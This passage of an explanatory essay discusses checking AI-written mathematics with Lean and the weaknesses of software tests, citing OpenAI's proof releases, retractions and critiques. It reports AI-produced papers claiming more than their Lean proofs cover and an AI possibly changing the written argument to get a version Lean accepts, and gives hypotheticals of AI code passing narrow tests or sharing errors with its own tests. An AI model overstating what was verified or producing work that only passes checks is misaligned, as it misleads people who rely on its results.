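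Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. In early October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, including one that proves a result about the Riemann zeta function. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that this paper has 199 pages, but the formal statement has nine lines and uses the standard definition from Lean's shared library. For another release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The reader still has to know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong definition, but doesn't have to follow the proof.

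About 42 percent of the 372 problems came with complete Lean proofs. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The results without Lean proofs need much more human work. According to the collection's own notes, quoted by Fortnow (2026) in *OpenAI Math Collection*, some of them "could have issues". Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues count another 14 proofs that needed repairs.

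A paper may also claim more than its Lean proof covers. In December, OpenAI published six papers on whether a four-dimensional space can have the same overall shape as a sphere but a different smooth structure, which determines how calculus works on it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. One example is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many exist. The Lean proof does not cover this claim, but a reader who saw only that "the proof passed Lean" might think it did.

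The written argument can also differ from the one that Lean checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. An AI may change the argument while producing a version that Lean accepts. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who studies the written proof to learn the method could be learning from a faulty argument. The paper also proves that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. That result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent an expert from checking one short statement.

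Even a correct proof may leave experts with work to do before they can use its ideas. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one AI-written paper explains routine steps at length but introduces the crucial idea deep in the text, without comment. Yuen acknowledges the Lean proof but writes that it "doesn't give me any understanding".

### What software tests leave out

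Tests for ordinary software give much weaker guarantees than Lean, because they usually cover only some of the possible inputs. Suppose an AI writes a program that splits a restaurant bill, and the only test is that $90 divided among three people gives $30 each. A program that always answers $30 would pass. So would one that rounds each share to the nearest cent, but it would split a $100 bill into three shares of $33.33, leaving a cent unpaid.

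More tests would catch both faults, and an AI can write them quickly. But if the same AI writes the program and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. An AI that takes "net sales" to mean sales before refunds could write a program that ignores refunds and a hundred tests with the same error, and the program would pass them all. To catch the mistake, somebody who knows what the company means by net sales has to work out at least one expected answer independently, or read the tests closely enough to see that refunds are missing.
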